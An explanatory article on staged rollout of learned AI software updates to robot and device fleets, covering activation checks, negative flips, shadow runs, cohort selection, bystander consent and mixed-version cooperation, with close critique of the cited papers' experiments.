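# Staged rollout of AI software updates to robot and device fleets, with trust levels and activation contracts for capabilities

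## What a fleet update is, and what changes when the software is learned

A fleet update is a software change that a manufacturer or operator sends over a network to a fleet, meaning many machines of the same kind, such as warehouse arms, delivery robots, cars or phones. Updates can fix faults and add skills without a technician's visit, but they also copy any new fault to every machine that installs them. Operators usually limit this risk with a staged rollout, in which they release the new version to a small part of the fleet, check the results, and expand to a larger part only if the results are good enough. Two newer proposals, trust levels and activation contracts, would be used alongside staged rollout. A trust level grades a skill by the evidence for how it behaves. An activation contract is a set of machine-checkable conditions under which a version may be switched on in a given environment.

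### From build to activation

Amazon's Robin arms are a useful example because the fleet is large and depends on a trained model. The arms pick packages one at a time from a pile, and *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that they pick up to 6 million a day. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023), also from Amazon Robotics, describes the model, which is trained on past picks to estimate how likely each possible pick is to succeed. A ranker puts the most promising picks first, and the system then checks those for collisions. Suppose the engineers retrain this model on newer data and want to install it on every arm. The steps below are the common pattern for networked devices, not an account of Amazon's own procedure.

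A build server bundles the trained weights with the code that runs them and gives the bundle a version number. It also adds a manifest, a file that lists what the bundle needs from the machine, such as a camera driver, a gripper type and a certain amount of memory. The version number belongs to one capability, a packaged skill such as picking, so engineers can replace that skill without changing navigation. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026), a paper on upgrading robot skills, also puts the skill's permissions, its intended environments and the information needed to undo the upgrade in the manifest.

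The maker then signs the bundle. The server computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Each robot uses its copy of the matching public key to check the signature and discards any file that fails. This protects against tampering and mix-ups, but it doesn't show that the model picks well, because a badly trained model can also have a valid signature.

Delivery copies the file to the robot's storage. Some arms will be offline or on a slow connection, so delivery across a fleet can take hours or days. Installation unpacks the file and checks the manifest against the machine. In a careful design, it also places the new version beside the old one. The check is needed because arms with the same picking model may still differ in configuration, which is the exact combination of weights, code, firmware, hardware revision and calibration on one machine.

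The old model makes every pick until activation, when the new version takes control of the arm. Activation can be very fast. Qin and colleagues cite LITHE, a system that links new control code into a loop running a thousand times a second without stopping the loop. Robot software already distinguishes between having a program and running it. ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework, gives programs separate inactive and active states. Qin and colleagues note that these states control whether a program runs but do not establish whether a particular version is fit to run. In their prototype, a registry stores new versions as candidates, and the component that assigns work to skills cannot use a candidate until a separate manager approves it.

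Most of the risk in an update comes from activation. A faulty picking model can't drop packages until it is active. If the whole Robin fleet is running at peak volume, a model that misses one more package in a thousand fails on 6,000 more packages a day. An operator can deliver a model to every arm on Monday night, activate it on twenty of them on Tuesday, and return to the earlier version (a rollback) without another download, because the old files are still there. Installation carries some risk too, because replacing a library that the old model also uses may change the arm's behaviour before the new model is activated.

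Some research fleets now collect data, train and deploy in a loop. In the training algorithm of *Learning While Deploying* (2026), the system keeps sending each robot the latest policy, the learned controller that turns images and instructions into movements, while training continues. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a loop in which up to 96 robots pool their recorded attempts, a training system updates one shared policy, and the new weights return to the robots, which may run different versions in the meantime. Success on a phone-packaging task rose from 79.2% to 98.3% across 120 trials on two robots outside the training fleet. Such gains give operators good reason to update often, but the same updates can also carry faults introduced in training to the fleet.

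### Negative flips

Updates can break ordinary software too. Qin and colleagues cite research on software libraries in which about a third of releases contained breaking changes, even though their version labels implied otherwise. But an engineer who edits one branch of a program can often work out which inputs reach that branch. Retraining changes a very large number of weights at once, and nobody can tell from those changes which packages the new model will now miss.

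An update can raise a model's average success rate while making it much worse on one kind of item. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 picks, the old model succeeds on 900 and the new one on 930, a gain of three percentage points. The new model could have fixed 30 of the old one's failures and lost none of its successes, or fixed 100 and lost 70. In this example it fixes 70 and loses 40, and all 40 losses are glossy plastic mailers. The test set holds 80 of these mailers, of which the old model handled 70 and the new one handles 30. At a warehouse that ships mostly clothing in such mailers, success on them would fall from 87.5% to 37.5%.

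The literature calls the lost cases negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate over all test cases:

negative flip rate = (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases)

In the example this is 40/1,000, or 4%. They also found that flips occur even when the design and data stay the same. They trained the same image classifier twice, with different random starting weights. Both copies reached 78.3% accuracy, but they differed on 10.4% of the validation images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other introduces errors on 5.2% of all images and corrects errors on as many, so accuracy stays the same. They attribute this to training, which can settle on many different solutions that have similar average error but make different mistakes.

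Real releases behave similarly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of open-weight language models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the step from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy by 1.2 points, or about two problems, but the new model failed 15 of the 125 problems that the old one had solved, or 12%. The paper divides by the cases the old model got right, so its rates are higher than they would be under the definition above. The rate depends heavily on the task. For the same pair of models, it was 2.6% on grade-school mathematics and 29.3% on a hard multiple-choice test, where overall accuracy still rose by 2.1 points. The models are small, at seven to eight billion parameters, and so is the programming set, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

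On the multiple-choice questions, the losses are largely borderline cases that the old model only just got right. The old model's low confidence predicts these losses with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On HumanEval the score is 0.45, and none of the other warning signs that Sheng and Lu tried worked across all tasks and updates either. If picking models behave similarly, an operator will have to run both versions on the same cases and compare the results one by one, because the average hides the losses and no known signal reliably predicts them.

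In robot controllers the damage can be much larger. Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, started with a controller that succeeded 90.8% of the time on ten simulated tasks. After further training only on demonstrations of new tasks, its success rate on the original ten fell to 16.6%. When the training also included recordings of the old controller's own attempts, the rate was 70.6%. The loss therefore depends a good deal on the training method. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) similarly reports that naive updates cause severe loss of skill, but that a method that replays earlier data robustly learned ten real-world tasks in sequence.

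Training can also reduce negative flips in classifiers. Yan and colleagues penalised the new model for departing from the old one, with extra weight on the cases the old one had right. This cut the flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and hardly changed the error rate. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), flips are most likely when a model gains new categories, and protecting the old categories can make the model worse at the new ones. A warehouse that retrains its model to handle a new kind of package is in roughly this situation.

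### What web practice leaves out

Companies that run websites have released software in stages for years. They send a small share of traffic to the new version, watch the error rate, and move the traffic back if errors increase. Qin and colleagues compare this practice with robot upgrades in a table, and the main differences are as follows.

| Concern | Web service or online model | Robot skill |
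|---|---|---|
| Trying the new version | Split traffic between copies | One actuator; the new version runs in a parallel simulator |
| Signs of trouble | HTTP status, response time, error rate | Records of execution: rule violations, anomalies, readiness to recover |
| Going back | Route traffic to the old copy | Restore the old version and check the runtime rules again |
| Environment | Region or data centre | Simulation, real robot, or space shared with people |
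| Limits | Service targets | Force limits, collision avoidance |

An actuator is a part that moves, such as a motor or gripper. The runtime rules are the limits and permissions that the system enforces while the robot acts. Unlike two copies of a web service, which can answer different customers at once, two picking models cannot command the same gripper at once. Blending their commands would produce a movement that nobody has tested.

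This contrast is strict only for one robot at one moment. An operator with several robots can split the work among them and run an A/B experiment, in which competing versions do the same kind of work side by side. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) reports one with 2 million physical picks in test cells that resemble working ones. But robots are less alike than servers. When Garg and colleagues changed the head camera's view in simulation, their controller's success rate on its own ten tasks dropped from 90.8% to 51.6% with no change to the weights. Good results on twenty arms are therefore weak evidence about an arm with a different camera mount.

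The difference in retrying is harder to get around. A browser that receives an error can usually resend the request easily, but a robot that drops a carton has changed the scene for its next attempt. The carton may be crushed, may be blocking another machine, or may have hit someone.

Some physical failures allow a second try. A missed grasp, for example, often leaves the package where it was. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) has the robot try the new policy first for a set number of trials, and fall back to the old policy or a scripted motion when the new one fails. The task can then succeed even though the new policy failed, so the method judges the individual skill as well as the finished task.

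A web server usually returns an error code when a request fails, whereas the Amazon experiment relied on a perception system to detect missed picks, meaning packages that did not end up on their mobile robots. This health signal comes from cameras and software, so it can be wrong. Anyone watching a new version also has to tell its failures apart from ordinary breakdowns. In the 96-robot run of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a local fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average.

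An operator who looks only at success rates can also mistake a worse update for an improvement. Qin and colleagues give the example of an upgraded grasp that succeeds more often but grips 40% harder and skips an optional alignment check. The force stays under the hard limit, so the runtime rules don't block any single action. But the anomaly rate rises from 0.05 to 0.18, and the rollback procedure loses the alignment check it relied on.

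### The origin of the three proposals

Qin and colleagues, based mainly at the Harbin Institute of Technology, developed a procedure for deciding whether a new version of a single robot's skill may replace the old one, and tried it on a simulated arm. In section 5.5, on the implications of the design, they suggest that the work could lead to more formal upgrade policies, such as "environment-specific activation contracts, capability trust levels ...". They later list activation contracts among the features that future robot operating systems may need. Neither passage specifies what a contract would contain, how many trust levels there should be or how large a stage should be, and they state that their prototype does not yet provide large-scale orchestration of upgrades across many robots.

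## Checks before a new capability version controls a robot

An upgraded skill can perform its task better and still cause problems on a particular robot. Other programs may call it in a way it no longer accepts, or the robot may have no way to recover when it fails. Qin and colleagues therefore put every new version through four checks, covering its interface, the runtime rules, its behaviour and recovery. The results determine how far the version may advance through a seven-stage pipeline.

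### The four checks

The interface check compares the manifests of the old and new versions, covering the skill's inputs and outputs, how other programs call it, the conditions that must hold before and after it runs, and the software it depends on. Some mismatches are hard to spot because the data keep their format but change their meaning. Suppose a new grasping skill reports an object's position relative to the camera, but the program that moves the arm reads it as relative to the robot's base. Both positions are three numbers in metres, so a data-type check misses the error. *ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on machine-readable descriptions of robot skills, reproduces this mistake in ROS 2. With a camera about half a metre from the base and turned by 90 degrees, the arm would have reached for a point 1.3 metres from the target.

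The check on runtime rules compares what the new version can do with what the current rules constrain. It mainly measures coverage, the share of the skill's modes of operation that at least one rule limits. If a skill has six modes and no rule applies to one of them, coverage is 5/6, or about 0.83. The version fails if coverage is below a threshold or if any uncovered mode is high-risk. For example, the new version might send commands straight to the motors, when the old one sent them through a layer that enforced the force limits.

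The behaviour check needs recorded runs of both versions. From these the system computes six averages for each version:

B = (success rate, time taken, retries, rule violations, anomalies, recoveries triggered)

It then measures the distance between the old list and the new one. A version is suspicious if its success rate rises while violations or anomalies get much worse. For example, a version that completes more grasps but retries many times and keeps moving after it should have stopped would fail.

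Because these are averages, the check can miss negative flips such as the arm dropping glossy mailers, which may not register as an anomaly. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the six numbers leave out rare events and patterns over time.

The recovery check covers whether the robot can still reload the old version, switch to a fallback skill, stop safely and recognise the new version's failures. In an example from *ECM Contracts*, the old grasping skill retries a failed grasp in the same pose with more force, while the new one tries a different pose. The inputs are unchanged, but the component that coordinates recovery relies on an assumption about what the arm does after a failure that is no longer correct.

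### Combining the results

In the prototype, the thresholds are 0.95 for the interface, 0.90 for the runtime rules, 0.85 for behaviour and 0.80 for recovery, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The pipeline goes down the list below and stops at the first line that applies, rather than averaging the four scores.

| Result | What the version may do |
|---|---|
| Interface incompatible | Nothing: rejection |
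| Runtime rules incompatible | Nothing: rejection |
| Runtime rules require approval | Wait for a person's review |
| Behaviour incompatible | Run in the sandbox only |
| Recovery incompatible | Run in the sandbox only, or wait for review |
| Behaviour conditional or recovery fragile | Enter a shadow run |
| None of these | Proceed towards activation |

With this rule, a good score on one check cannot make up for a failure on another. In the experiments, one faulty version that required extra permissions scored 0.83 on the runtime rules and 1.00 on every other check, for an average of about 0.96. It would have passed a threshold of 0.95 on the average, but the rule rejects it.

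However, the experiments do not show that the rule beats a cut-off on a well-chosen average. Qin and colleagues list a composite score for each version, which is close to the plain average. The versions they rejected all scored 0.957 or less, and those they accepted scored 0.961 or more, so a cut-off at 0.96 would have produced the same decisions. That cut-off would have been fragile, since the gap is only 0.004.

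### From registration to rollback

The first stage, registration, enters the new version in the registry as a candidate, with its origin, permissions, dependencies and estimated risk. The second stage, validation, runs the interface and runtime-rule checks, which can be done this early because they need only the manifests and the current rules. A version that fails either check goes no further. The behaviour check comes later because it needs evidence from the next two stages.

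In the sandbox test, the new version runs in isolation. It first does ordinary tasks, then tasks with noisy sensors, delays or missing tools, and finally tasks designed to provoke actions beyond its permissions. In the shadow run, the old and new versions receive the same live inputs, but only the old one controls the arm. The system logs differences between their outputs and between their execution records, along with the warnings each version triggers.

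Activation, the fifth stage, depends on fixed thresholds and written rules, so an engineer can trace why a version passed. The version may receive full control, control under certain conditions, or control only after a person approves. In the sixth stage, monitoring, the system can leave the version alone, restrict it, call for a person, or return to the old version. The last stage restores the old version if necessary and saves the history for later investigation. In simulation, about 80% of rollback attempts succeeded.

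### How well the screening worked

The first experiment covered three simulated skills: grasping an object, aligning it and placing it. For each skill, Qin and colleagues made six good upgrades and eight faulty ones, for a total of 18 good and 24 faulty versions. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which set the random conditions of each run. Screening blocked 18 of the 24 faulty versions and accepted all the good ones.

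These numbers amount to six detected faults out of eight, because the same eight faults appear in all three skills with identical scores, and the detection rate did not vary between seeds. By the paper's own account, the faults were also designed to violate the checks, so the experiment shows that the checks can find the kinds of fault they were written for. It provides little evidence about how often a retrained model would have a fault of some other kind.

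It is also unclear which faults passed the checks. According to the setup, two of the eight faulty versions of each skill have degraded recovery. The results table has no such group. It lists two "marginal" faults per skill instead, and these are the ones that passed. The text describes one as a small rise in anomalies and the other as a small loss of recovery readiness, but their individual scores are almost the same, each slightly low on rules, behaviour and recovery. According to the discussion, six of the 24 faulty versions followed "exactly this pattern", meaning the grasp that grips 40% harder. But that grasp's anomaly rate rises by 0.13, far above the limit of 0.05, so it does not match the marginal faults. All the rejected versions in the list of individual scores have a perfect recovery score, so the recovery check did not block any fault.

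The detection rate depends heavily on the thresholds. Lowering them by 10% cut the rate from 75% to 37.5%, while raising them by 10% increased it to 100%, with no reported loss of good versions. The original thresholds were chosen using only two good and two faulty versions per skill, so an operator with a different robot would have to set them again.

The abbreviation FAR needs care as well. Appendix E of the paper defines it as the false accept rate:

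FAR = (faulty versions activated) / (all faulty versions)

In the screening results, though, Qin and colleagues use a FAR of 0% to mean that no good version was rejected. They also report 0% for immediate replacement, which activates every faulty version and should score 100% under the definition, as it does in a later table. In the experiment on deployment profiles, FAR is between 54% and 64% even though the pipeline intercepts every faulty version, so there it appears to measure good versions rejected. If so, the pipeline rejected more than half of the good versions in that experiment and none in the screening experiment.

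### Faults from real robot software

In *ECM Contracts*, the same group argues that researchers cannot show that a check predicts real failures if they build the modules and label the faults themselves. The group therefore tried a related set of checks on bugs that others had documented in ROS software. They first froze the checking program so that they could not adjust it to fit the answers, then reconstructed each module's description from its published interface.

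One collection held 221 bugs, most of which were outside the scope of such checks, such as build errors and firmware faults. The checks predicted 10 of the 32 bugs scored from this collection (31%) and 10 of the 16 in a second collection from ROS 2 (62%). The strongest existing method predicted 6% in the first and 19% in the second. In a typical success, an update to mavros, a package that links ROS to drone autopilots, renamed a data channel from "gps" to "global_position" and removed a service. Programs that still used the old names stopped working properly.

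The checks wrongly rejected only one of six real versions in which developers had fixed the fault, but the samples are small. The checks missed both recovery bugs in the ROS 2 collection, because recovery faults usually appear during execution and a program that reads declared interfaces cannot detect them. The collections contained no permission bugs. Real faults therefore provide some support for checking interfaces before activation, but the case for checking runtime rules and recovery rests on reasoning and artificial faults.

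### Repeated upgrades

The second experiment followed a simulated robot through several rounds. In each round, one skill received a new version, which might be good or faulty. The table gives the results after the last round, averaged over 15 seeds. An activation is unsafe if the activated version leads to unsafe execution.

| Measure | No upgrades | Immediate replacement | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
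| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Runs with rule violations or near-violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The difference in unsafe activations is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the 60% figure depends on how many faulty versions the experiment included. Its standard deviation is 49 points, which is consistent with nine of the 15 runs ending at 100% and the other six at 0%. In that case, each run's result would depend on whether its last upgrade was faulty. In the screening experiment, 57% of the versions were faulty, and a similar mixture of upgrades would be enough to explain a figure near 60% for immediate replacement. A developer with one faulty upgrade in fifty would gain much less from the pipeline in each round.

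Qin and colleagues also write that unsafe activations escalate under immediate replacement. In their graph, the rate reaches 100% in the fourth round but is lower by the last. This looks more like chance variation in the upgrades than a steady increase in danger.

The pipeline's task success rate was 5.5 points lower than that of immediate replacement (p = 0.094). If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 9% of such experiments, which is too often to rule out chance. However, this is not evidence that the methods perform equally well. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 0.6. The paper calculates that reliably detecting a gap of the observed size would take 25 to 30 seeds, and it considers a modest loss in task success likely.

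The paper also claims that the pipeline keeps most of the benefit of upgrading, but its averages do not support this. Immediate replacement gained 7.4 points over no upgrades, while the pipeline gained 1.9, about a quarter as much. These gains are uncertain too, but on this evidence the pipeline's main achievement is safety.

The experiment's description has gaps that make the numbers harder to interpret. The setup section specifies five seeds and eight rounds per skill, but the results come from 15 seeds and six rounds. The setup also names PyBullet, a physics simulator, as the platform. However, the paper gives a running time of 89 milliseconds for one seed with all three strategies, and two to five seconds for checking a single version with physics. At least the timed runs must have used a much simpler simulation, and it is unclear which kind produced the success rates.

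A second companion paper, *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that added checks can reduce task completion. The benchmark changed a skill's version or permissions in the middle of 25 simulated household tasks. A planner with explicit checks detected every change and violated none of the new permissions, but it completed only 80% of the tasks. A planner designed only to finish the task completed all of them, but it detected 40% of the changes and violated permissions in half the cases. The planner with checks also scored only 0.32 out of 1 for adapting after an upgrade, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of rechecking a plan under new permissions. Qin, Luan and colleagues wrote both the scenarios and the correct answers, so the exact size of the loss may not carry over to other robots.

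### Sandbox tests and shadow runs

The third experiment tested whether shadow runs find problems that sandbox tests miss. Per seed, the sandbox tests found 24 cases of drift towards or beyond the runtime rules, 18 stalls and 6 cases of weakened recovery. The shadow runs found 17 more cases of rule-related drift, some more stalls and 8 cases of unstable retrying, a problem the sandbox tests missed completely. The sandbox tests accounted for 60% of the detections and the shadow runs for 40%.

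The 40% is a share of the problems that either method found, so it excludes regressions that both missed. Appendix E defines a more useful measure, the share of regressions after activation that were already visible in the shadow run, but Qin and colleagues do not report it for this experiment. An operator therefore cannot conclude that shadow runs will catch 40% of what the sandbox misses.

The paper also estimates the effect of removing one stage of the pipeline at a time (ablation). Unsafe activations rose from 0% to 6.2% without shadow runs, to 10.4% without monitoring, and to 12.5% without sandbox tests. With only the interface and runtime-rule checks, the rate was 16.7%. These figures suggest that static checks need to be followed by actual runs, which is plausible for learned skills because a manifest does not describe everything a model will do.

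The finer comparisons are weak. Qin and colleagues conclude that removing the sandbox does less damage than removing monitoring, but in their own table removing the sandbox does more damage on five of six measures. In every version of the pipeline, the shares of faulty upgrades detected and activated add up to 75%, which leaves a quarter in neither group. They calculated the results for the reduced pipelines from records of the full one. They report that new runs of two reduced pipelines agreed to within two points, but their limitations section lists the same two among the runs still to be done.

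Both kinds of test have limits that better statistics would not remove. A sandbox contains only the objects and disturbances that engineers put into it. Friction, worn motors and irregular delays may be missing or modeled inaccurately. Qin and colleagues have not yet tried their pipeline on a physical robot. They expect some versions to pass every check in simulation and then behave differently on a robot because real motors respond late.

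A shadow run gives the new version real inputs instead of artificial ones, but it cannot show how the world would have responded to the new version's actions. Suppose the old picking model chooses a carton from a pile and the new one would have chosen a mailer. The arm picks up the carton, so the next camera image shows the pile without it, and the new model makes its second decision in a situation its first would not have produced. Nobody finds out whether the mailer would have slipped or whether removing it would have brought down the rest of the pile. The disagreement also does not show which model was right.

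The problem grows with the length of the task, because the new version never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. For example, a robot retries after a failed attempt, but in a shadow run the new version makes no real attempts that could fail. The design in Qin and colleagues' comparison with web services addresses this by running the new version in a parallel simulator, which predicts what its actions would have done. Those predictions reintroduce simulation errors and are likely to be least reliable for contact with soft, slippery or tightly packed objects.

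Shadow runs are a good way to find crashes, slow responses and forbidden commands on live inputs without letting the new version move anything. To learn whether its grasps hold on real packages, an operator has to give it control of a real arm.

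## How a staged rollout works

In a staged rollout, the operator activates a new version on successively larger parts of the fleet, moving to the next stage only if the results of the current one meet conditions written beforehand. The machines updated in one stage are called a cohort, and engineers often call the first cohort the canary. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing web services, calls the machines that keep the old version the control.

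Under this definition, a release that grows on a timer is not fully staged, because nothing depends on the results.

### Similar practices

A staged rollout gives the new version full control of a few machines, unlike a shadow run, which Google calls traffic teeing when done on a website.

An A/B test also compares two versions side by side, but it is meant to show which design works better, while a staged rollout is meant to show whether the new version has broken something. *Canary Release* (2014), a short guide to the method, advises against using one trial for both, since the experiment may disturb the measurements that should reveal a fault. It adds that an A/B test may need days of data, while a web canary should finish in minutes or hours. Both kinds of trial are slow on robots, because robots complete far fewer tasks per hour than a website handles requests.

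A feature switch turns a function on or off within a version that is already installed. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway between a company and the language models it uses. The gateway always counts usage, and a separate switch determines whether it enforces limits. Administrators first observe new limits without blocking anything, then turn on enforcement for a pilot group or for everyone. If they turn it on for everyone, the release is all at once, even if the code was installed over weeks.

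In a blue-green swap, the operator keeps two complete copies of the system and moves all traffic from one to the other, as *Blue Green Deployment* explains. A robot can do something similar with two software slots. The swap is easy to undo, but if the whole fleet swaps on the same night, no machines remain on the old version for comparison.

The stages in Qin and colleagues' pipeline are successive tests on a single system, while a staged rollout repeats the activation stage on more and more machines.

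### The procedure

1. Fix the release manifest. The operator freezes the files and settings, so that every cohort receives the same release. According to *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a candidate must not change itself during the canary, because it would no longer be the version that passed the earlier tests. In a fleet that trains while it works, as in *Learning While Deploying*, each new set of weights would normally count as a new candidate.

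2. Choose the cohorts. The operator lists the eligible machines and assigns each to a stage. Sanghi (2026), in *Staged rollouts become safety evidence*, recommends also recording which machines actually installed the update and what happened afterwards. Two failures mean something different if 40 robots are running the new version than if 100 are.

3. Write the gates. A gate specifies what to measure, the acceptable limits and the observation period. Sanghi, an engineer at the industrial-vehicle company Cyngn, gives an example in which the 95th-percentile processing time must stay within budget and restarts must stay at their usual rate. If either limit fails, the rollout pauses. The gate should also name the person who can stop the rollout, because otherwise people have to settle that during an incident.

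4. Update idle machines. Viam's *Manage software versions and rollouts*, the documentation for a robot management platform, warns that a software module restarts when it updates. An operator can set up a sensor that reports when maintenance is allowed, and the robot then holds its updates until that time. Firmware may need a reboot as well. In a developers' discussion, *How are you handling firmware updates on fleet robots without bricking one?*, one participant points out that a robot still running old firmware until it reboots has a version mismatch that the rest of the system must handle.

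5. Hold for a set time. The period must cover at least one complete job and should include demanding conditions. Google notes that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a trial during a quiet week can miss them.

6. Compare with machines still on the old version. Both groups should work during the same period, because a busy Monday differs from a Sunday whatever the software. The operator also has to keep their figures separate. In Google's example, a version that fails 20% of requests receives 5% of the traffic, which adds only one percentage point to the overall error rate. That is easy to mistake for noise.

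7. Expand, wait, stop or reverse. If the gate passes, the next cohort receives the update. If there is too little evidence, the operator waits for more. If a limit fails, the rollout stops, and the operator decides whether the updated machines should return to the old version. In *RoboLineage* (2026), a system for managing successive robot policies, software recommends one of four similar choices and a person confirms it. The procedure in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* is stricter: a candidate that misses any requirement loses its place to the current policy.

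Staging also keeps most of the fleet on the old version for longer. If the update repairs a dangerous fault, each day of delay exposes more people to it. Sanghi suggests reserving the full sequence for changes that affect safety and using a shorter canary for low-risk updates. If operators always followed this rule, urgent safety repairs would be the slowest to arrive, so they also have to consider how dangerous the old version is. Sanghi notes that neither UN Regulation 156 nor ISO 24089, which both cover software updates for road vehicles, requires a particular rollout pattern.

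### Who goes first

A random cohort differs from the rest of the fleet only by chance, so its results are a fair estimate of the whole fleet's. The documentation of 3we, a small robot project, describes a 24-hour test on one or two internal robots, followed by 48 hours on a randomly selected 10% of the fleet. However, a small random cohort can easily miss uncommon hardware. If 50 robots in a fleet of 1,000 have an older gripper, a random cohort of 20 has about a 35% chance of including none of them.

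Another option is to start where a fault would do the least harm. Web companies often release to their own employees first, and a robot maker can start in its own test hall or a warehouse with wide aisles and no visitors. But these places may lack the wet floors and crowded corridors that make robots fail. In a hypothetical example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), three sites have success rates of 88%, 86% and 72%. An operator who tested only at the first site and expected the same rate at the third would overestimate it by 16 percentage points.

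To build a stratified cohort, the operator divides the fleet into groups that may behave differently, such as hardware revisions, and selects some robots at random from each so that every group appears in the early results. The number of groups grows quickly when several attributes are combined. Three gripper revisions, two camera mounts and four kinds of site make 24 combinations, so a cohort of 24 robots has only one of each. One robot can show that a configuration doesn't work at all, but detecting a slightly higher failure rate with one robot may take a very long time.

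A sensible compromise is to start with a few robots at a low-risk site and then move to a stratified cohort that includes difficult sites. The first stage can reveal crashes and gross errors. Google similarly recommends relying on the clearest signs of trouble in a small first stage and adding subtler measurements in larger stages. Good results at the low-risk site justify moving to the stratified cohort, but not to the whole fleet.

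### People near the first cohort

A pedestrian who passes a delivery robot has not agreed to take part in a trial of its new software. *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper on data from self-driving cars, makes the same objection to tests on public roads, which it treats as experiments on everyone the cars encounter. Passengers can consent before they get in, but a company cannot get consent from everyone on the street.

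Research ethics allows some exceptions to informed consent. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025) studied trash barrel robots controlled by hidden operators in a public space. Cornell University's ethics board waived parts of informed consent because the risk was minimal and the study would not have been practicable otherwise. The researchers had permission from the organisation that manages the space, but they did not ask for consent from people who were only passing by.

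That reasoning does not apply to a car or a heavy robot, which can seriously injure someone. For self-driving cars, *Mutual Benefit* draws on the US rules for emergency medical research, which allow some studies of patients who cannot consent but require public disclosure. It argues that approval by public authorities achieves many of the same aims, and that companies should also share what they learn about the risks.

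The usual reply to the objection is that releasing an update to every robot at once exposes more people, who have not consented either. Suppose a faulty update causes one collision per 100 robot-days, and the operator needs a day after the first collision to stop the update. During that day, about ten more collisions would be expected if 1,000 robots were running the update, compared with 0.2 if 20 were.

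This is a good argument for staging an update that the company would otherwise release everywhere, but the update may still be too unsafe to try near the public, and the same neighbourhood need not always go first. An operator can spread the burden by rotating the first cohort among comparable sites, and can tell people nearby about the trial. In a warehouse, the employer can also ask the workers for consent, although some may not feel free to refuse.

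### A fleet that opens vials

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a hypothetical rollout of a new cap-opening policy to robots that handle laboratory vials. Besides the model weights, the manifest specifies how the software prepares camera images, the units and scaling of the policy's actions, the controller's code and settings, the motor-drive firmware and the supported hardware revisions. Each robot also has its own camera, tool and force-sensor calibration, which engineers cannot simply copy from another robot with the same parts.

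The laboratory therefore has to validate the whole configuration. An example from *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), helps to explain why. If a robot's tool is at 0.10 metres, an absolute target of 0.12 metres and a relative movement of 0.02 metres produce the same motion. Now suppose the new weights produce absolute targets, but one robot still has a controller that treats them as relative movements. The policy outputs 0.12, the controller adds this to the current position, and the tool moves towards 0.22 metres, 10 centimetres too far.

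After checks on interfaces, recorded data, simulations and control hardware, a small group of robots opens vials with the new release under supervision. The group includes robots of each hardware revision, and its trials include many repeated cycles with warm motors. Other robots do the same kind of work with the old release. The new release must pass gates for sample quality, completed tasks, contact forces, temperature, human interventions and recovery time.

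Suppose both groups make 10,000 attempts, with the same mix of two gripper revisions. The figures below are invented.

| Gripper | Attempts per group | Successes, old release | Successes, new release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision A | 8,000 | 7,600 (95%) | 7,840 (98%) |
| Revision B | 2,000 | 1,900 (95%) | 1,760 (88%) |
| Both | 10,000 | 9,500 (95%) | 9,600 (96%) |

On average, the new release is one point better. But on revision B, failures rise from 100 to 240 because more caps slip. If the gate applied only to the average, the operator would expand the rollout and cause more failures on every robot with that gripper. A gate for each configuration catches the regression, so the operator stops the rollout and takes the affected robots off the work schedule.

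Supervision makes the comparison harder. When a person takes over from a robot, nobody finds out whether it would have dropped the vial. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* recommends reporting a range for the failure rate among the attempts. With k known failures and m attempts that ended in an intervention with no known outcome, out of n attempts, it is:

k/n ≤ failure rate ≤ (k + m)/n

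With no known failures and 12 unresolved attempts out of 500, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 2.4%. This range matters because supervisors may watch a new version more closely and intervene earlier, which could reduce its known failures even if its grasp had become worse. Comparing the versions' upper limits would reveal the extra interventions, but would also count every unnecessary one as a failure.

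The success rate also leaves out the time robots spend stopped. The Shanghai monograph recommends counting valid results per scheduled hour, with time for stops and recovery included in the hours. A release that succeeds slightly more often but needs much longer to recover may produce fewer opened vials per day.

### Robots on different versions that must cooperate

The laboratory could keep revision B on the old release and continue the rollout on revision A, but it would then have to run two versions indefinitely. Every staged rollout requires running two versions temporarily. Mixed versions can be dangerous even without robots. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million after it failed to install an update on one of its eight servers.

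Suppose two arms pass vials to each other. In version 1, the giving arm lets go when it feels the receiving arm pull. In version 2, the receiving arm no longer pulls but sends a message when it has a secure grip, and the giving arm then lets go. Two arms on the same version work together, but if their versions differ, the giving arm waits for a signal that never comes, and neither arm can continue. Engineers who tested only matching pairs would miss this problem. With three versions in use, there are nine combinations of giver and receiver to test.

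The simplest solution is to put cooperating robots in the same cohort and update them together. Google gives similar advice for data processing, where the machines that work on one item should all be in the canary group or all in the control group. Updating teams together leaves fewer independent groups to compare. For example, 50 robots in teams of five make only ten groups.

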